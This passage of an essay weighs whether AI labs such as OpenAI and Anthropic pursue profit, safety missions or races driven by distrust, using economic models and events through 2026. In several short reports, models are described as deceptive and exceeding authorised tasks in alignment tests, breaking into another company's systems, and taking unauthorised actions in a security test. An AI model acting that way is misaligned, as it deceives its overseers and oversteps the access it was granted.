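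In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm that does not maximise profit can still raise money if it offers investors at least the going rate of return. If the going rate is 10% and a firm could return 20% at best, the entrepreneur can give up half of the possible return. Only firms whose best possible return just equals the going rate have to maximise profit. All funded firms would be in that position only if there were enough equally good firms to absorb all the money on offer, for instance because anyone could instantly copy the best one. Even a short delay in copying lets some firms give up profit and still get funded, and AI labs take months to copy one another.

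This second result matters more for AI than the survival result, which concerns the very long run. Dutta and Radner also assume that extra capital brings diminishing returns, whereas AI labs raise money on the promise that more computing power will keep bringing returns. The surviving firms in their model hoard cash, which has little to do with caring about safety.

Other work has found further gaps in the selection argument. Schaffer showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm with market power can outlast profit-maximising rivals by giving up some profit if this costs them even more. Freedom from the profit motive may therefore not make labs gentler, because a lab willing to give up any amount of profit to beat its rivals might do the same. Blume and Easley found that inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones, because which firm is more profitable depends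 on which others are in the market and how much capital they have. They also note that Friedman would be right if financial markets were complete, meaning that people could trade on every possible future event, and investors had correct expectations, because firms that failed to maximise profit would then get no money in the first place.

Investors' expectations about AI are far from reliable. They disagree about how soon AI will transform the economy, and a founder who can persuade enough of them can go years without showing a profit. Friedman thought a firm that didn't maximise its returns could survive only "by the addition of resources from outside". AI labs have depended on such resources for most of their existence.

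### Amoral drift

A lab that can afford to give up some profit may still stop wanting to. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) describe how this "amoral drift" could happen to a publicly traded company even if most of its shareholders have a conscience.

In one of their examples, a company can make $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution damage. The clean choice is better for society by $10, and shareholders who care enough about pollution would vote for it. But a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for the whole company and announces that anyone who refuses to sell will later have to accept a price based on $110. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision almost certainly won't affect the outcome. If the bid succeeds, those who sold are better off than those who didn't. If it fails, those who sold can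 buy their shares back at the old price, based on $100. So they all sell, the company pollutes, and the bidder gains $30.

The same strategy doesn't work in reverse, because a public-spirited billionaire would have to pay $150 for the dirty company and would own one worth $100 after cleaning it up. Hart and Zingales assume that people avoid harm when they feel responsible for it but get no lasting satisfaction from having prevented it, so nobody accepts the $50 loss. This seems too pessimistic about AI, since OpenAI began with money from donors who expected no return.

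Hart and Zingales think the drift is weaker than it used to be, because American companies can now in effect force a bidder to win a shareholder vote. It persists partly because many directors believe, wrongly according to Hart and Zingales, that the law obliges them to maximise the value of the shares.

Hart and Zingales also doubt that competition always drives out good behaviour. Suppose a factory can make 100 units at a cost of $1 each if it pollutes or $2 each if it doesn't, and the pollution does $120 of damage. When the price is $3, staying clean means giving up $100 of profit. When competition cuts the price to $1.50, a clean factory can't cover its costs and has to close, but its owners give up only the $50 they could have made by polluting. Doing the right thing now costs the owners less, but it means shutting down, which staff and managers will resist. If there is just one rival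 and it pollutes, closing also gives it the whole market and may prevent very little damage. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that someone else would do anyway. A safety-minded AI lab faces a similar question when it considers dropping out.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, argues that AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which designed their boards to resist shareholders, have guarded against the wrong people. Start-ups can't pay their best researchers and their computing suppliers entirely in cash, so they also pay them in equity, a share of the company's future value. The chapter calls these researchers and suppliers "superstakeholders". They gain if the company becomes more valuable, as shareholders do, but they can also cripple it by leaving, which most shareholders can't.

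Equity also changes how much risk employees want the company to take. An employee on a fixed salary gains little from a gamble that might double profits and could lose their job if it fails, so they would usually prefer the company to avoid it. An employee with shares gains if the gamble succeeds, and AI researchers are in such demand that they don't have to worry much about finding another job. In February 2024 OpenAI's staff could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, nearly three times the $29 billion of the year before. In the funding model, these employees and suppliers help to set k, because the lab has to satisfy anyone whose departure would ruin it.

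The chapter suggests granting staff more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. It acknowledges that safety is hard to measure and that share awards usually depend on about three years' performance, while some dangers would take much longer to appear. It also suggests low-interest debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon their mission, which would make abandoning it costly for the existing owners. But the lab would need investors willing to accept a low return for the sake of the mission, and they are scarce. If there were plenty of them, k would be low and the lab wouldn't need the debt.

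### OpenAI's changes of structure

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Its founders said they wanted to develop AI without a duty to make money for anyone. They came to believe they couldn't keep up without far more capital, so they created for-profit subsidiaries under the nonprofit board and sold stakes in them. OpenAI told investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", and investors, including Microsoft, agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times what they had put in. A cap that high is not much of a sacrifice, since an investor who put in $10 million could still take out $1 billion.

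In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to resign in large numbers, and Microsoft assured them all of jobs. Outside investors began pulling out of a deal to buy employees' shares and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him soon left. The board formally didn't answer to shareholders and had no duty to make a profit, but it couldn't run a lab without researchers or computers.

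The *Harvard Law Review* chapter presents the episode as superstakeholders protecting their profits, though it acknowledges that this is speculation. The employees had a lot of money at stake, but people who admired Altman, or who thought the mission would fail if the company fell apart, would have signed the same threat to resign. The board was not simply choosing safety over profit either, since two of its former members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later testified that there had been concerns about Altman's truthfulness. The episode is therefore good evidence of who had power over OpenAI, but much weaker evidence of what they wanted.

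OpenAI then announced that it would turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would hold a significant stake. Delaware, where many American companies register, requires directors of such a corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a public benefit named in its charter. This gives directors legal protection if they put safety ahead of profit, but very little forces them to do so. Courts rarely second-guess how directors balance these interests, and the people affected can't sue. Investors can still demand whatever return they like.

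Elon Musk, a co-founder who had contributed $38 million, sued OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed the nonprofit mission. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he asked the court to redirect $150 billion to a charitable trust and undo the for-profit structure. He also wanted Altman removed from the board.

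The three-week trial produced evidence of several different motives among the founders. Musk told the jury that "it's not OK to steal a charity". OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody had promised OpenAI would stay a nonprofit forever and that Musk sued because he couldn't control it himself. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that both Altman and Musk had wanted to be chief executive in the early years, and that Brockman disclosed a stake worth about $30 billion. Altman testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they thought no single person should control human-level AI.

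Brockman's $30 billion stake gives him a strong reason to favour the for-profit structure now, but it doesn't show why he favoured it when he had no idea what the stake would be worth. Altman and Musk have given accounts of their own motives, but both have a lot to gain from being believed. The emails and diary entries shown in court are better evidence in principle, at least where the writers didn't expect an outsider to read them. A founder can also want to benefit humanity, get rich and be in charge all at once, in which case no document will show a single motive.

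On 18 May 2026 the jury decided after about two hours that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Its verdict was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed the claims. So the court never ruled on whether the founders' early exchanges with Musk had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman broke such a trust by restructuring OpenAI so that the nonprofit board no longer had sole control of the for-profit arm, or whether they unjustly enriched themselves. Musk said he would appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that this would be difficult, because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

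### Anthropic's trust and the stock market

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, is also a public benefit corporation. As an additional safeguard, it has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no ordinary shares to profit from. The trust holds a special class of shares, which Anthropic's charter entitles to elect three of the five directors from May 2027 or eight months after the company has raised $6 billion, whichever comes first. Anthropic seems to have passed $6 billion in the first half of 2024, so according to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, the trust should have been able to choose a majority of the board by 2025.

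The trustees serve one-year terms and elect one another. When the chapter appeared, two of the original five had left and nobody had replaced them. Companies controlled by foundations, such as Carlsberg, are fairly common in Europe, and research has found them reasonably profitable. This is evidence against the view that the market eliminates every firm with mixed aims. But these companies seem to do best when the foundation's directors see themselves as the company's owners, and trustees who might be gone in a year may never see themselves that way.

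It's also unclear who would stop the trustees if they neglected their job. Anthropic hasn't published the trust agreement. Its legal advisers say the company can sue to enforce the agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Shareholders might well sue trustees whose caution cost them money, but they have little reason to sue trustees who let the company do something profitable and dangerous.

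If Anthropic's directors acted much as OpenAI's board did in 2023, the trust could protect them from shareholders who wanted to remove them, but it couldn't stop the staff from leaving. Google and Amazon are both major investors in Anthropic, which probably makes it harder for either one to dictate terms than it was for Microsoft at OpenAI.

*OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, May 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were each planning a massive initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. The verdict in Musk's lawsuit removed one obstacle to the offering by OpenAI, whose valuation had reached $852 billion.

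A listing would make both firms more like the companies Hart and Zingales had in mind, with many small shareholders who don't feel responsible for what the company does. Employees could sell their shares more easily and would see the price every day, so they would notice at once if a safety decision had cost them money. But a listed company can also raise money from ordinary people, some of whom may accept a lower return from a lab they trust. Founders can also keep control by giving their own shares extra votes, as the founders of Google and Facebook did. I expect the pressure for profit to grow overall, because fund managers who answer for other people's savings seldom think they are entitled to give up returns.

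### Telling a mission from a disguise

Watching what firms do, as Friedman recommended, doesn't always reveal what they want. When k = 1 in the funding model, a lab devoted to safety and a lab devoted to money both choose 0.4. Economists have studied the same problem for decades in American health care, where nonprofit and for-profit hospitals compete for patients.

*Hospital Objective Functions* lists several things a nonprofit hospital might be trying to do, such as treating as many people as possible or doing the most good for society, but also considers that it might be a "for-profit in disguise". Most studies find little difference between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, except that for-profits charge more. But Horwitz (2003), in *Why We Need the Independent Sector*, compared the services of every urban general hospital in the United States over eleven years and found large differences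 between types of owner. Nonprofits systematically offered services in the public interest that other hospitals didn't, though she did not claim that ownership caused this.

Hospitals that switch between nonprofit and for-profit status give better evidence of cause and effect. *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* (Herpfer, Lin and Maturana, 2024) uses changes in state laws on converting nonprofit hospitals into for-profit ones. For-profit hospitals spent less on emergency rooms and on patients covered by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and focused more on revenue. Nearby nonprofit hospitals then had more emergency visits and higher emergency costs. Competition had evidently not forced the converted hospitals to behave like for-profits before they converted, and their nonprofit neighbours remained willing to take on the work they shed.

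Researchers could look for three kinds of evidence about an AI lab's objective. One is profit the lab gives up. A lab that turns down money it could safely have earned probably wants something else, and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's contract terms may be an example. But it is hard to know how much a lab gave up. In the funding model, a lab at 0.7 sacrifices 9% of its profit, but an outsider who doesn't know the profit curve might think profit peaks at 0.7 because customers pay for reliability. A refusal that looks expensive this year may also bring in customers and recruits later. The best evidence would be a large sacrifice that the lab made without publicizing it and could not expect to recover.

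An outsider can learn more from how a lab behaves when funding pressure changes, because this doesn't require knowing where profit peaks. If k rises from 0.91 to 0.99, the lab that wants safety drops from 0.7 to 0.5 and the lab that wants speed goes up from 0.1 to 0.3. The lab that wants profit stays at 0.4, since it was already making as much money as it could. An unexpected bill that is the same whatever the lab does has the same effect as a rise in k. *How do nonprofits respond to negative wealth shocks?* applies this reasoning to hospitals that lost money in the 2008 stock market collapse. A hospital already charging the most profitable prices gains nothing by raising them after a loss, so one that does raise them had probably been charging less than the most profitable prices.

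*Using Cap-and-Trade to Regulate Hospitals' Provision of Essential Services* (Chang and Jacobson, 2009) describes California's earthquake rules, which created a similar test. Hospitals had to strengthen or replace buildings that might not withstand a major earthquake. The cost depended largely on the buildings' age and location, and hardly at all on the hospital's goals. The economists Marsh and Warren used these costs to study which services hospitals ran themselves and which they contracted out. Contracting out can save money, but the hospital loses some control over how the work is done. Nonprofits made different choices from for-profits, especially where quality mattered most, but their choices moved closer to those of the for-profits when they faced the building costs.

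The funding model predicts this response from an organisation that had been giving up profit for something it valued. If the nonprofits had really been maximising profit, they would already have made every worthwhile saving, and the new bill would have given them no reason to change. The result doesn't show what they valued, because a hospital that kept services in-house for the good of its patients could have reacted in the same way as one whose managers simply liked running a large organisation.

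OpenAI's history resembles one half of this test. Each time it needed much more capital, it moved to a structure that suited investors better, as a lab with a mission would if k kept rising. But founders who had wanted money from the start would also have dropped the nonprofit structure once it got in their way. The two would behave differently when money became easier to raise, because only a lab that still had its mission would use the slack to return to it. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion in 2023 to $852 billion in 2026, while the nonprofit's control over the business weakened. This is weak evidence against the mission explanation, because the cost of staying at the frontier was also rising steeply.

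The remaining kind of evidence is effort that outsiders can't see. A lab that wants only a reputation for safety will publish policies and test results but put less effort into work outsiders can't check, such as testing models it uses only internally. A lab that cares about the outcome will put effort into both public and hidden work. Hidden effort doesn't prove good motives, because a company that cares only about profit also wants to avoid an accident that would ruin it. Neglect of hidden work is stronger evidence about motives, because a lab with a strong concern for safety would be unlikely to neglect it unless it was short of money or believed the danger was small.

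Outsiders usually learn how careful a lab is through a leak, a resignation or a lawsuit, so their evidence is unrepresentative and tends to be unflattering. Regular inspections would give a fairer picture, but they would also make this test of the lab's motives less useful, because a lab that expected an inspector would have a reason to be careful whether it cared or not.

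## Mission

Labs that want AI to turn out well for the world can be impartial or distrustful, and the two kinds can behave in opposite ways. An impartial lab doesn't mind who brings about the good outcome. A distrustful lab expects its rivals to handle AI badly, so it strongly wants to get there first.

The two labs have the same objective and differ only in what they believe about other people's competence. Distrust therefore differs from enmity, because a distrustful lab would welcome a rival's safe success but doesn't expect one. Both look like a wish to win from outside, but a distrustful lab would worry less if it had good evidence that its rivals were careful, while a lab with high enmity would still want to beat them.

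Distrust can lead a lab that wants only a good outcome to cut its precautions. In Armstrong and colleagues' three-lab example, impartial labs that know nothing about anyone's capability take full precautions, a safety level of 1. Now suppose that one lab has no enmity towards the other two but believes they have set their safety at 0.5. If it takes full precautions, it has only a 4% chance of beating them. Cutting its own safety to 0.75 raises that chance to 14%. By its own estimate, the chance that the winner's AI is safe then rises from 52.1% to 53.5%, the highest it can achieve.

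If the lab is right about its rivals, its choice makes the world slightly safer. If its rivals were taking full precautions, the lab has created a 14% risk of catastrophe where there was none. If all three labs think this badly of one another, each chooses 0.75, each is wrong about the others, and the risk is 25%. Showing the labs one another's real precautions would be enough to return all three to full safety.

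### Why caring more can speed up a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players who are each deciding whether to deploy AGI first. V is the value of a working AGI to the player who deploys it, I is the cost of deploying it, and D is each player's loss from a catastrophe. The AGI works safely with probability π. In the harshest version of the model, the player who comes second gets none of V.

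Start with two players who are equally careful.

1. Deploying first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I.
2. Letting the rival deploy first is worth −(1 − π)D, because a catastrophe harms both players whoever causes it.
3. The incentive to go first is the difference between the two, πV − I.

D has dropped out, so the severity of the catastrophe gives neither player a reason to let the other go first. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". A player wants to go first whenever V exceeds I/π, but deploying AGI has a positive expected value only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With I = 0.2, D = 2 and π = 0.8, those thresholds are 0.25 and 0.75. Between them is what Tan calls the "suicide region", where players rush to deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. Doubling D raises the upper threshold to 1.25 and leaves the lower one at 0.25. A higher probability of failure does restrain the players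 a little, because it makes them less likely to collect the prize. If π fell to 0.4, the lower threshold would rise to 0.5.

Now let a lab believe that its own AGI would be safe with probability π_self and its rival's with a lower probability, π_rival. The catastrophe terms no longer cancel, and the incentive to go first becomes

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". Suppose V = 1, I = 0.2, D = 2, π_self = 0.8 and π_rival = 0.5. The prize contributes 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and distrust contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Half of the total incentive of 1.2 therefore comes from distrust. The table shows how this changes if the lab cares more or less about catastrophe.

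| Cost of catastrophe (D) | Value of deploying first | Value of letting the rival deploy | Incentive to go first | Part due to distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −2.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

A lab indifferent to catastrophe has the weakest reason to hurry. In the bottom row, the lab is keenest to go first, even though it thinks deploying its AGI is worse than nobody ever building one. At D = 2, it would already want to go first even if AGI had no commercial value.

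Distrust also weakens one of Tan's remedies, sharing the prize. If the two players split the value of a working AGI equally, equally careful players have no reason to go first. The distrustful lab in the middle row would still have an incentive of 0.55 to go first, because the prize was only part of its reason to race.

All this assumes that the rival will deploy its AGI if the lab holds back. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race has already begun, but it does a great deal of the work. Let q be the probability that the rival deploys if the lab doesn't, and suppose both get 0 if neither does. The incentive to go first is then

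π_self V − I + D[q(1 − π_rival) − (1 − π_self)].

Caring more about catastrophe speeds the lab up if the expression in square brackets is positive and slows it down if it is negative. So the lab has to compare the risk that its own AGI fails with the risk that its rival deploys one that fails. In the example, the lab's own AGI has a 20% chance of failing and the rival's has a 50% chance, so caring more about catastrophe speeds the lab up only if q is above 40%. If the lab thinks its rival is just as careful as it is, the expression is negative at any q below 100%, and caring more slows the lab down.

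A mission therefore raises safety when the lab thinks its own AGI is the greater of the two risks. When the lab thinks its rival's is greater, the mission makes it hurry. Hurrying is good for the world if the lab is right about this, but bad otherwise, and the lab is often likely to be wrong, since two labs can't each be safer than the other and people are seldom good judges of their own carefulness. Haste also makes the lab less safe, because in Tan's model the chance of success grows with the time spent on safety research. The value of q also depends partly on the lab itself, because when two distrustful labs watch each other prepare to deploy, each has good reason to raise its estimate of q.

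### Which mission do the labs say they have?

Tan cites Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as examples of people who justify racing on the grounds that they are safer than their rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denies that Anthropic's strategy, which he calls the "Race to the Top", aims to reach powerful AI before less careful developers do. Anthropic is meant to show that careful practices are possible, so that competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. In Tan's terms, this would raise π_rival and shrink the saviour premium.

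The same essay also contains some distrust. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, giving this as one reason not to stop. He might mean that they would lose control of it, which is distrust, or that they would use a safe system to oppress people, which is enmity. He also concedes that his strategy works best for the company in the lead and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

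OpenAI's behavior is just as hard to predict from its stated mission. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and Greg Brockman give keeping people in control as a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company that sincerely holds that objective could speed up or slow down, depending on what it believes about the risks.

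Statements are easy to make, so it makes more sense to look at what the labs have done, what they gave up each time, and whether a company that wanted only profit but had a reputation to protect would have done the same.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI came close to describing an impartial mission. It would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

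A distrustful lab could also have made this promise, since OpenAI would decide which projects counted as safety-conscious and might never find one. The promise also required little of OpenAI in 2018, when it was a nonprofit and the trigger looked remote, and it would appeal to the donors and researchers OpenAI needed. A profit-seeking lab in the same position would gladly have made it.

A company's promise to step aside for a competitor is more informative when the company might have to keep it. By April 2026, when Altman published new principles for OpenAI, Anthropic's valuation had reached $800 billion, about the same as OpenAI's. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, notes that the new principles don't mention stepping aside for anyone. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments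 and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This commits OpenAI to much less, because it specifies no trigger and doesn't require the company to stop competing. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI had already dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured.

Profit is the obvious explanation for dropping the promise, since investors who have paid for a lead don't want the company to hand it over. But Altman's new principles suggest an explanation based on a mission. He now argues that the main danger is a few companies controlling superintelligence, and that the remedy is to give everyone access. If he is right, putting OpenAI's people and computers behind the leading project could increase that danger. Still, OpenAI could have kept the promise and added a condition about concentrated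 power. Dropping it just as a rival caught up is mild evidence that OpenAI cares who wins.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic faced far greater consequences for refusing the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the option to use Claude, the company's AI model, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow its use for fully autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The government declared the company a "supply chain risk" and told federal agencies to stop using Claude. On 28 February OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon.

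According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, insiders expected the blacklisting to cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the following years. The courts have since reduced the damage but not removed it. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had acted illegally. Her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier but blocked it from telling military contractors to stop doing unrelated business with Anthropic (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). A month later, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from Defense Department work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering a further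 appeal.

A company that cared only about profit and reputation would probably have objected in public and then settled for some vague wording. Anthropic did benefit commercially. Desmarais reports that some users boycotted ChatGPT over OpenAI's deal and moved to Claude, and a company that sells AI to cautious businesses may gain from being seen to stand by its rules. But Anthropic couldn't have counted on these benefits in February, when the government was threatening its business well beyond the military.

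Anthropic and the Pentagon nearly settled. On 4 March, five days after Hegseth announced the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator Emil Michael wrote to Anthropic that "we are very close here" on the language. Axios found that many people at the company or advising Amodei thought a deal had almost been reached and wanted him to revive the talks. So Amodei may not have expected his refusal to cost close to tens of billions when he made it. But he held out after the cost became clear, which is harder to explain by profit.

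Anthropic's refusal to take part in mass surveillance is the best evidence that it wants something besides money. But the refusal concerns how customers use a finished model, and a lab can restrict that while still training its next model as fast as it can. The refusal is therefore little evidence of whether Anthropic would give up a lead for the sake of safety.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

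In September 2023, Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recounts that Anthropic once committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. This promise bound Anthropic whatever other companies did.

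On 24 February 2026, in the same month as the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic replaced its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the second list unilaterally. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), justifies this by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

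That is the distrustful lab's reasoning almost word for word. It holds if, by Anthropic's own estimates, q is high and π_rival is low.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The American government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. And some of the strongest protections might be impossible for any company to provide alone. The research institute RAND, for example, had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

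An appendix to the policy describes what Anthropic will still promise, depending on its competitors. In the appendix, a "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that doubles the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
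| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall level of protection, delaying as needed |
| A competitor has a clearly better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The top row matches how the leader behaves in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a lab can be only as careful as its lead allows. The middle row matches how a player behaves in a Stag Hunt, showing restraint as long as everyone else does. Neither row covers the case most like the present, in which several labs are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. In that case Anthropic promises nothing definite, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing anyway. Both promises to delay require clear or strong evidence about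 competitors, so uncertainty favours continuing development.

Giving up the old promise cost Anthropic no money and removed what could have become a huge liability. A profit-seeker would have done the same and given much the same explanation. Two small signs suggest that Anthropic was sincere. First, it openly said it had considered keeping the promise on paper by defining the higher danger levels so that compliance was easy, and it chose not to, though this would have attracted less criticism. Second, it requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals being dangerous too. This makes it a little harder to use rivals as an excuse, though not much harder if the directors share the chief executive's opinion of them.

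In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic refused work that OpenAI took on almost at once, so by the argument that others will go ahead anyway, the refusal achieved very little. Yet Anthropic accepted that argument when it changed its policy on whether to stop training. The company was apparently willing to lose a lot of money but not its place at the frontier. A developer with a distrustful mission would behave this way, but so would one that simply wanted to win.

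### Models held back

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations, to secure their own software. The company gave up sales to everyone else for about two months, until it released a model of the same class with added safeguards in June. Any company with a reputation to protect would have been tempted to do this, because it would have been a disaster for the model's maker if criminals had used it to break into banks. Announcing that a product is too powerful for general sale also helps to advertise it.

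OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had dropped the model's planned October release because it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI lost weeks of sales on a model it had already paid to train, while its rivals were releasing theirs. But businesses don't want to buy software that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so a profit-seeking company might have done the same. Holding back a model that customers would have liked would be much better evidence of a mission.

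Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that both companies also interrupted training that summer. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Anthropic then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

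A pause in training gives up some of a lab's lead, as the old *Responsible Scaling Policy* would have required. The Pentagon refusal didn't affect that lead. However, both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and a firm whose software has just broken into another company has a strong commercial reason to stop, find the fault and be seen to do so. The pauses covered only some training and ended within weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that they were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of decisions made as problems came up.

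Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a disaster small enough to survive, will not slow the race, and will speed it up if the players distrust each other, because it makes them take D more seriously. But an accident in a lab's own systems should also make the lab less confident in its own safety. If π_self falls from 0.8 to 0.5 in the earlier example, the saviour premium disappears and the incentive to go first drops from 1.2 to 0.3. Two labs that have just had similar accidents have less reason to think that either is the safe one. The pauses don't refute Tan, because they lasted only a few weeks and the players in Tan's model are about to deploy AGI, but they are what we would expect if the labs had become less confident in their own safety.

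Anthropic went further in November. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay in January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from model-building teams to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved.

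A delay is more impressive when it doesn't follow an accident, and transferring staff costs more than issuing a press release. But Anthropic had just listed its shares, and they rose by about 7% when trading opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought that the delay would cost little, or that it made a ruinous accident less likely. Unconfirmed rumours that the company had found ways to defeat encryption could also have moved the price. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that the delay was a painful sacrifice.

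A six-week delay is also too short to tell the two missions apart. In Tan's model, a lab's chance of success after t years of safety research is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the speed at which it learns. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the lab has reached 80%. Another six weeks of research would raise its chance of success to about 81%. An impartial lab that thinks its rival is equally careful would wait for that improvement. A distrustful lab that thinks its rival has a 50% chance of failing would also wait, if it thought the rival had less than about a 4% chance of deploying in those six weeks. The two labs would choose differently if the delay were long enough for the rival to overtake.

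### The people who left

Some of the harshest criticism of these companies comes from former employees. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

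According to Nolan, several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and some of them argue that it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

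This argument challenges the weakest point in the case for a distrustful mission. Anthropic's reason for not stopping alone takes its rivals' speed as given. But if they are hurrying partly because Anthropic is ahead, Anthropic helped create the high q it gives as its reason for continuing. Amodei partly concedes this when he says that being ahead accelerates the field, but he thinks the good influence outweighs the acceleration. He cites Anthropic's record, including occasions when it gave up revenue or part of its lead for the mission. Outsiders can roughly estimate how much it gave up in only a few of these cases.

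Critics also doubt that π_self is as high as the labs believe. Amodei says the right choices can make the risks of AI very small, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that he asserts this without really arguing for it. This probability matters because, in the earlier example, a lab that thought it had a 50% chance of failing would have no saviour premium, however badly it thought of its rivals' motives.

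Someone who resigns from a well-paid job to issue a warning is probably sincere, and may have seen things that outsiders haven't. But people who are content don't resign in public, and many colleagues with access to the same information have stayed. The resignations are also better evidence that the companies are taking serious risks than that their motive is money. A researcher could leave Anthropic believing that Amodei is sincere but badly wrong about how safe his company is.

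Outsiders could answer that last question more easily than they could judge anyone's motives. Amodei says Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, independent specialists who have access much like an employee's. A company that cared only about its reputation would have some reason to avoid such evaluators, unless it could choose lenient ones. Anthropic's reason for staying in the race would be much weaker if they found that it was no more careful than its competitors. Showing that it was more careful would also take comparable evidence about the others, so evaluators would have to work inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well.

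## Prestige

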